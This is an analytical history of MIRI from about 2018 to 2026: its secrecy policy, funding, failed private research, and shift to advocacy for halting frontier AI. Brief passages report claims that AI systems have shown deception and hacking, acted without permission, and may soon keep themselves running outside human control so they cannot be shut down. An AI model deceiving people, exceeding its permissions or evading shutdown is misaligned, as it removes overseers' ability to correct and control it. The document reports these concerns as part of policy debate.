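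On LessWrong, Ben Pace called the policy "a very bad strategy" for outreach and building the field, though he thought it made sense for a group that only wanted research progress. Donald Hobson pointed out that future researchers prepare for the work by reading what MIRI publishes, and suggested posting even rough notes once MIRI was confident they were safe. TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on related problems, did not want to spend it rediscovering what MIRI already knew. Maxwell saw some value in separate efforts. He noted that NASA has had three teams write the same software independently and gone with the majority when the versions disagree, because the teams are unlikely to make the same mistake. That method requires comparing the versions, though, and nobody could compare an outside design with one that MIRI kept private.

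Donors had a harder problem, because important secret results look the same from outside as no results, and researchers can sincerely believe they are making progress when they are not. Yet if donors pay only for what they can read, they reward people for publishing ideas that may be dangerous. Publication had made a difference to funding, since Open Philanthropy cut its 2016 grant after reviewing MIRI's papers, though one could argue that donors had always had to trust MIRI's judgment because few of them could follow its public mathematics. After 2018, a similar review of MIRI's main research would have required confidential access.

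Outsiders also lost the yearly scores MIRI had published for its research. In MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019), Garrabrant rated the published work lower than he had predicted in three of five areas and as he had predicted in the other two. For research on how an agent can model a world that contains it, he had predicted a 3 on the five-point scale but gave a 1. MIRI explained that more of the research had stayed private than he had expected, so the scores were a poor guide to overall progress. It made no predictions for 2019 because it could not say what it would disclose.

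That left supporters with general impressions. The same review called progress on the new directions "steady and significant" but much slower than MIRI would have liked. In December 2019 Soares reported that he felt less confused each week. He gave the example of realising that order theory, the mathematics of ranking and comparison, was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. He was disappointed not to have more exciting results by then, as he had expected, but still thought they would come "reasonably soon".

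Hiring suffered less than Soares had feared. MIRI looked for recruits at four-and-a-half-day workshops on AI risk, which it paid for programmers to attend. It ran eight workshops in 2018, and one participant joined full-time and four became interns. By December 2019 MIRI had added eight research staff, including one on a six-month trial, and a ninth was due to start in February. It had nearly met its goal of ten, and planned to hire about ten more by the end of 2021.

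### Donors and grants

Soares wrote that MIRI had considered the drawbacks of secrecy too great in earlier years, and that this had changed partly because money was less scarce. In 2017 MIRI took in $5,849,500, more than two and a half times the 2016 total. About 42% came in cryptocurrency, whose prices were then soaring. Besides the anonymous gift of $1.01 million, Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of Ethereum, gave $764,970, Christian Calderon gave $367,575 in bitcoin, and three professional poker players gave $295,899 in bitcoin. In 2018 MIRI raised just over $5.1 million, including $1.02 million from a second anonymous Ethereum investor, based in Canada.

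The year-end fundraisers brought in less each time, while spending rose:

| Fundraiser | Highest target | Raised | Donors | MIRI's spending that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $1.25 million | $2,504,625 | 358 | just under $2.1 million |
| 2018 | $1.2 million | $946,981 | 345 | just over $3.75 million |
| 2019 | $1 million | $601,120 | more than 259 | about $6 million |

The 2018 fundraiser passed its first target of $500,000, which MIRI (2018) had set to cover the next year's ordinary spending, but missed its second, which was meant to fund faster growth. In *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019), MIRI revised the total up slightly, to $951,817 from 348 donors.

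In *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020), MIRI listed eight possible causes of the 2019 shortfall and said it did not know how much each had mattered. One was the nondisclosure policy. Several donors had said they disagreed with it or could not compare MIRI with other charities without more published research. Another was the low price of cryptocurrency, but that explains little of the fall from 2018, when cryptocurrency holders were already giving only about 6% of the total.

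Matching drives, in which sponsors add to what other people give, probably mattered more. MIRI took part in three in 2018 but only one in 2019. The largest 2018 drive matched $229,000 of gifts to MIRI, about two thirds of the following year's drop. Secrecy clearly put off some donors, but it may not have been the main reason for the poor result.

Open Philanthropy, MIRI's largest funder, renewed its support in February 2019, three months after MIRI announced the policy. In April 2020 MIRI (2020) reported a further grant of $7,703,750 over two years, its largest to date. According to Open Philanthropy, a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgments. The new grant and the remainder of the 2019 grant together came to $4.38 million a year, roughly 60% of MIRI's expected budget. Open Philanthropy had planned for Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, to provide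 $1.46 million of the new grant, but it later ended the partnership and other funders supplied the money.

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative added $300,000, half of what MIRI had been expecting, and the Long-Term Future Fund gave $100,000. Over the year the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave another $903,000. MIRI held no fundraiser that winter because it already had so much support and wanted firmer plans before asking donors for more. It was coming to depend less on small donors, and its secrecy had made it harder for them to judge.

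### "Largely failed"

In April 2020, MIRI said that the new grants put it in "an unexpectedly good position to grow". In December, it reported limited progress on the research it had hoped to expand. Soares wrote in MIRI's strategy update that the private project to find an alternative to gradient descent had "largely failed", by which he meant that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work.

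He named three possible causes but did not know which was responsible: MIRI might have carried out the work badly, the problem might be too hard, or the underlying theory might be wrong. The cause would matter to anyone considering a similar project, since a better team could fix bad execution but not a false theory. Outsiders had no code or experiments to judge from, and MIRI announced no plan to release any. Some of its staff still had hope for the theory and were trying to rescue the projects. Others turned to different experiments, and some left.

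MIRI gave up on the project partly because progress was slow. Soares thought that general AI might arrive before the work could pay off, so MIRI would do better to look for another plan. Two years earlier he had expected privacy to bring "a significant net speed-up". Nothing MIRI reported supports that forecast, though the project might have gone even more slowly in public. He did not name a lack of money as a cause. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million that year, exceeding its central estimate of $6.8 million mainly because of the pandemic.

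In March 2020 many of the researchers left Berkeley to live and work together in quieter places. MIRI credited the move with quicker feedback and more changes of direction, the largest being the decision to turn away from the 2017 programme.

MIRI's work on agent foundations, which had run alongside the private project, continued after that project failed. Most of this work was also private by default, and MIRI warned that what it published was not representative. In 2020 Garrabrant published "Cartesian Frames", which introduced a new way of describing agents. The usual model treats an agent and its environment as separate things connected by fixed inputs and outputs. In Garrabrant's, the boundary between them depends on how one chooses to divide up the situation. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the true state of the world may not be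 among the possibilities one has considered. Garrabrant and Demski also expanded "Embedded Agency".

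## The turn to policy and public communication

### From the 2021 conversations to TIME

In 2020, Soares reported that the private research had largely failed, and he had no replacement to offer. MIRI made its outlook public in late 2021 by publishing a series of long written conversations in which Yudkowsky argued with other researchers, including Richard Ngo and Paul Christiano, about how hard alignment would be. Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and did not think hard work alone could fix it. He thought people could only hope that his picture of the world was wrong somewhere, and prepare to make use of the error if it turned up.

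Bourgon later summarised what MIRI had tried to convey in these and other writings from 2021 and 2022. MIRI thought smarter-than-human AI would probably arrive soon, and that nobody knew nearly enough to align it. In its view, most alignment researchers were either working on something other than the main difficulties or assuming them away. Giving up would be a mistake, but so would accumulating optimistic assumptions, since any breakthrough would probably come from an unexpected direction and people who had stayed realistic could make better use of it.

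This diagnosis came with hardly any plan. Governments could in theory agree to stop, but the obstacles looked so obvious to MIRI that until 2023 it had much more hope in alignment research, despite the lack of progress. In his March 2023 TIME article, Yudkowsky nevertheless presented a worldwide moratorium on large training runs as the minimum governments would have to agree on. MIRI was surprised that many people hearing about the danger for the first time reacted sensibly to the article and to the interview he had given the podcast Bankless that February.

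Bourgon took over from Soares as MIRI's leader in the same months. He had been chief operating officer, according to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), so a manager now led an institute that researchers had led since 2015.

### The 2024 mission and strategy update

In January 2024 Bourgon gave MIRI three objectives:

- Policy: make it more likely that the major governments agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better and can keep it away from malicious or careless actors.
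- Communications: explain MIRI's view of the situation to a broad audience, mainly as a means to the policy objective.
- Research: continue some alignment research, and add research that supports the other two.

Policy and communications would probably come first. Bourgon attributed the change to the events of 2023. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some MIRI staff more than they expected, and made it more plausible that developers could build dangerous AI with few or no new algorithms. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, had spoken publicly about the danger. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. At the Senate forum Bourgon attended, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking everyone for their probability of doomsday.

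These events are good evidence that people had begun to listen, but much weaker evidence that governments would act. A senator can ask for a probability without agreeing to shut down an industry. Bourgon wrote that policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to work. He also thought that early groundwork might be useful later, for example after a serious AI disaster that fell short of extinction.

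The case therefore depended at least as much on MIRI's pessimism about research as on its hopes for politics. In a written statement to the Senate forum, Bourgon said that alignment was probably solvable but might take a research effort lasting generations. MIRI expected to have much less time than that. In an autumn 2023 poll, most of its researchers estimated how long it would take to build general AI, as defined by the forecasting site Metaculus. The median answer was 9 years and the mean 14.6. The majority said less than ten, but one researcher's answer of 52 years pulled the mean up. These estimates were, on the whole, sooner than the staff had expected in 2017. If both of Bourgon's estimates were about right, alignment research could not succeed unless somebody gave it much more time.

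MIRI wanted the halt to be temporary, and said it would be an enormous tragedy if nobody ever built superintelligence. But Soares and Yudkowsky no longer thought people should attempt alignment at their present level of ability. They wanted to make humans more intelligent first, perhaps by "uploading" (copying a mind into a computer), and leave alignment to those smarter people. On the EA Forum, one reader replied that uploading is probably many decades away. If so, the halt would have to last about that long, which would make an already unlikely treaty even harder to keep.

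Lisa Thiergart, the research manager, agreed that a push for regulation could help in the short term. In the longer run, she wrote in her footnote, MIRI was better at research than at communications and should do more research that regulators can use, such as working out how to base safety standards on measurements. She wanted to aim technical arguments, supported by experiments where possible, at government science advisers, regulators, and decision makers in AI companies. She expected more from influencing those companies and from a consensus among researchers than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

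MIRI took up part of her advice when it set up the technical governance team. The rest was about whom to persuade, and the communications strategy that followed in May mostly took the opposite approach.

### Asking for a shutdown

Gretta Duleba, the communications manager, wrote in the May 2024 strategy that MIRI aimed to convince the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI worldwide. She argued that ordinary legislation would not be enough, because politicians would weaken it with compromises until it was ineffective. They would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that building misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children.

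She also had a "less dramatic request", that governments and AI companies install an off-switch, meaning the international controls on computing power and the working procedures that would let them halt any dangerous AI development if they later decided to. The off-switch needs to cover more than the large training runs discussed in the TIME article, because researchers also make AI more capable by improving its algorithms, and they can test many improvements in small runs.

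The off-switch is a compromise of sorts, although MIRI had just explained why it distrusted compromises. It lets a government that is unsure about extinction prepare without first agreeing with MIRI. But a government that doubts the danger has little reason to pay for elaborate controls, so MIRI still has to do some of the same persuading, even for this smaller request.

Duleba's main audience was policymakers and their staff. She also wanted to reach their advisers, especially those with national security experience, and the general public, whose opinions elected politicians follow. She did not expect to convince most AI experts and did not think MIRI had to. She still wanted to argue with very technical readers, because only they could hold MIRI to a high standard.

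Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic, but she refused for three reasons. First, many organisations already took the pragmatic line, though their staff often agreed with MIRI in private, so few were speaking candidly. Second, audiences were tired of political manoeuvring and could tell when someone was manipulating them. Third, a watered-down message would not persuade anyone to take measures as drastic as the ones MIRI wanted. The third reason is the strongest, since a listener who hears that AI carries some manageable risks has no cause to support a worldwide shutdown. However, it shows only that blunt speech is necessary for MIRI's goal, not that it is enough. Duleba accepted that MIRI might lose credibility and invitations in the short term.

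She planned three products: a new website that made the basic case to newcomers, a short book for general readers, and a detailed online reference for the complications the book would leave out. She called this lasting work "rock" content, and called news and social media "wave" content. People might hear of MIRI through wave content, go to rock content to learn more, and then subscribe to something that kept reminding them.

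She also listed things the communications team would not invest in. It would not organise protests or other grass-roots advocacy, because others did that better. It would not build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, because it would be too late by the time anyone could demonstrate the worst ones. It also would not try to make Yudkowsky more famous, since MIRI already depended too much on his time and energy and hoped to find another spokesperson.

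### The website, the book and an old argument

MIRI delivered all three products within about sixteen months. From February 2025, its new website carried an introduction titled *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). *The Problem* argued in five steps that AI will not stop at human ability, that superintelligence will probably pursue goals, that those goals will probably be wrong, that building it with the wrong goals would be lethal, and that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can prevent this. It did not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two.

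Yudkowsky and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025, alongside the online reference. It reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list. In its December appeal, MIRI (2025) said the reviews were often polarised and listed endorsements from people as different as Whoopi Goldberg, the economist Ben Bernanke and Steve Bannon. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that Representative Brad Sherman held up the book in Congress in January 2026.

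MIRI thought it was too early to judge the book's effect with confidence. It said that strangers and friends now seemed more aware of the issue, and that several members of Congress had told it the book had influenced their thinking. MIRI did not name these members, and politicians are often polite to authors. MIRI also said it remained to be seen how much of this would lead to action.

The promotion put Yudkowsky in front of millions of viewers, despite the plan not to raise his profile. Afterwards, other MIRI leaders took on more of the public speaking. In the spring of 2026, Soares made most of the appearances MIRI reported, including a debate hosted by the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, and Bourgon spoke on Fox News.

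The book also revived an old complaint about Yudkowsky's forecasts. A commenter called Yarrow, responding to the December appeal on the EA Forum, quoted a critical review by Clara Collier in *Asterisk* magazine. Yarrow argued that as late as 2015 or 2016 Yudkowsky had expected general AI to come from symbolic AI, in which programmers write the rules of reasoning, rather than from deep learning, in which a neural network learns from data. According to Yarrow, he then changed his mind without explaining why and kept nearly the same conclusion.

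Duncan Sabien, who worked for MIRI, replied that Yudkowsky had always been fairly agnostic about how anyone would build general AI. He said that any system powerful enough to be really useful would be very hard to make safe, and that deep learning made the problem worse because nobody designs the details of the result. He used Yudkowsky's analogy of Stockfish, a very strong chess program. Nobody can predict its moves against a human, but it is easy to predict that Stockfish will win.

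Another commenter cited a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky as evidence that he had not favoured traditional symbolic AI. Yarrow had been relying on memories of an old Facebook exchange. According to a later copy of the comments on MIRI's appeal, Yarrow looked up the exchange in January 2026, admitted misremembering important details, and asked readers to treat the recollections as unreliable.

That answers the most specific charge. Another commenter made the better objection that Sabien was defending the claim that superintelligence would be hard to make safe, while the book claims it would very probably kill everyone. An AI might win and still make a deal with people, or it might have no goals of its own. The Stockfish analogy doesn't help much here, because people know Stockfish will win from having seen it play many games, and they know what winning means in chess. Sabien answered that recent systems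 had shown the deception and hacking that MIRI had long predicted. This counts in MIRI's favour, but people who thought extinction far less likely also expected AI systems to misbehave.

### Designing a halt

The technical governance team worked on what a halt would involve. It had launched its own website by February 2025, according to MIRI (2025), and in the same year it published a research agenda built around the off-switch. In one paper, the team compared four ways governments might respond to AI that was about to surpass humans, and concluded that all except a halt carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. The team also helped write an annotated draft treaty, which appeared on the book's website, and later developed it into a draft international agreement.

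A draft rebuts the claim that nobody could write such a treaty, though it cannot make governments sign one. The hard part is verification, because each country must be able to check that the others are not secretly training AI on their own chips. In December 2025 MIRI said that its researchers had dealt mostly with high-level questions, such as whether anyone could monitor the relevant computing power, and were only beginning to work out what laws and tamper-proof hardware the monitoring would require. MIRI wanted to turn the work into packages that a politician could use immediately.

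The researchers also took part in working groups on the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act. The UN secretary-general's scientific advisory board invited Aaron Scher, a member of the team, to speak about verification, and a committee of the Canadian House of Commons invited Bourgon to testify. According to MIRI, some people in government and at think tanks called the team's papers the best of their kind. In 2026 the team published six more papers for a workshop at a major machine learning conference. This work is much closer to what Thiergart had asked for than the book was.

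### Asking for money again

In May 2024 Duleba promised that MIRI would hold a fundraiser later that year, its first since 2019. MIRI dropped the 2024 fundraiser and announced one in December 2025 instead.

MIRI dropped the appeal because it did not need the money yet. In December 2024 it expected to end the year with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years. It had spent about $5.6 million, less than planned, and its investments had done well. It still invited donations and asked supporters whether they were interested in giving, because it did not know whether people who had funded alignment research would also fund communications and policy.

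One reader thought it unusual that the post gave "barely any details" of what MIRI had done that year, and asked why donors should choose it over similar organisations. A member of the communications team conceded the point about detail and said that much of the year had gone into hiring, a larger office and long projects that MIRI had not yet announced. They added that it was reasonable for donors to wait until MIRI made a proper request.

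A year later, MIRI had more work to report but smaller reserves. It had spent about $7.1 million in 2025 and expected to have $10 million left. It planned to spend about $8 million in 2026 and wanted two years of expenses in reserve, so it asked for $6 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund would match the first $1.6 million.

The appeal raised $3,402,437, or 57% of the target, as MIRI reported in *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Of this, $1,802,437 came from about 350 donors and the rest from the match. More than half of the donors were new, though returning donors gave 62% of the money. MIRI called it the strongest fundraiser in its history, but this is true only with the match included, since the donors' own gifts came to less than the $2.5 million raised in the 2017 fundraiser.

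In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete MIRI's fundraising target, and shortly afterwards Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. MIRI said the new money had roughly tripled its reserves. As of early December 2026, MIRI's front page had no new fundraising appeal, although supporters could still give through its donation page.

Small donors had meanwhile complained again that they could not judge what they were paying for. On the EA Forum, one asked MIRI for a list of its results and costs over several years, and blamed its secrecy policy for the lack of this information. An employee replied that secrecy was no longer the reason. The employee said MIRI wanted freedom to try unusual projects, most of which would fail, and that donors who preferred predictable results should give it less.

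The questioner then asked which past projects had succeeded and how MIRI could tell. The employee, giving a personal opinion, named agent foundations and the book as clear successes. The employee thought the private research had been the right bet but had produced "(essentially) nothing", which is blunter than anything in MIRI's strategy updates. The employee also thought that MIRI judged its own chances of success quite accurately. Until 2018, readers could have checked that kind of claim against the yearly predictions and scores MIRI published for its research, but MIRI had published nothing similar for the new strategy. The appeal's budget listed $3.2 million for outreach, $2.3 million for research and $2.6 million for operations, but it did not show what the book had cost or what MIRI would count as a failure.

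### News and advertising in 2026

MIRI spent part of 2026 on the "wave" content that Duleba had put second. *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) explains that MIRI's daily news service also covers jobs, robots, privacy and low-quality AI content. MIRI hopes that readers who come for these subjects will be more willing to hear about extinction. This approach is gentler than the "full unvarnished message" of 2024, though the writers still give their honest opinions.

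That September, Jacob Coxon drew wide public attention when he resigned from Anthropic, warning that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, noted that similar warnings had not had such an effect before. MIRI responded with a front-page post that begins "Meeting the moment", which links the new public debate to Coxon's resignation, to calls by AI executives and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown, and to a series of incidents in which AI systems had acted without permission. In another post, which Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed for MIRI, Scher wrote that the institute had been warning of extinction for over two decades and that the policy world had only recently learned of the danger. A memo for policymakers argued that AI agents may soon be able to keep themselves running outside human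 control, so that nobody could simply shut them down.

The autumn's events are consistent with both sides of the January 2024 disagreement. Bourgon had wanted to lay policy groundwork in case policymakers and the public became more alarmed. Thiergart had expected more from people inside AI companies, and a resignation and an employees' appeal started much of the new debate. MIRI's years of warnings may have influenced some of those people, but it is hard to say how many.

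In November MIRI launched *Do not accept*, an advertising campaign made with the agency Don't Panic. Its website imitates the terms and conditions that people agree to without reading. Visitors learn that they have accepted, among other things, that AI is already escaping its makers' control, that companies keep breaking their safety promises, and that all this "will very likely kill everyone". They can watch a film and add their names to a refusal. MIRI also planned to show the film in cinemas and to advertise outdoors in New York.

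MIRI had ruled out grass-roots advocacy in 2024, but collecting names from the public comes close to it, as did its summer requests that readers contact their representatives. The site also makes a stronger claim than some of its evidence supports. The first item under the line about killing everyone is the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Its signatories agreed that the risk should be a global priority, but people can believe that and still think extinction is quite unlikely.

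In *rcc's Shortform* on LessWrong, rcc (2026) was glad that MIRI was spending money on communication but doubted that the film would convince newcomers. Rcc objected that the film does not define superintelligence and that it shows extinction would be terrible, which nobody disputes, without explaining why AI would cause it. Viewers have to visit the website for that argument, and rcc thought the film gave them little reason to go.

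Caleb Biddulph replied that many people already distrust AI companies and know the idea of murderous machines from films such as *The Terminator*. He said there were already plenty of intellectual arguments about AI risk, and that many people respond better when an emotional appeal comes first. Seth Herd thought any advertising was better than none, because a cause that never advertises looks as if few people care about it. rcc agreed about emotion but said that most people know AI from bad helpdesk chatbots, so the link to *The Terminator* would seem far-fetched to them.

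Nobody in the exchange had figures on how viewers responded. Duleba wrote in 2024 that MIRI found it hard to measure which channels worked, and MIRI said in its 2025 appeal that it needed to hire someone to find out which arguments and formats were working. A film with a sign-up page is easier to test than a book, since MIRI can compare places where the advertisements ran with places where they did not.
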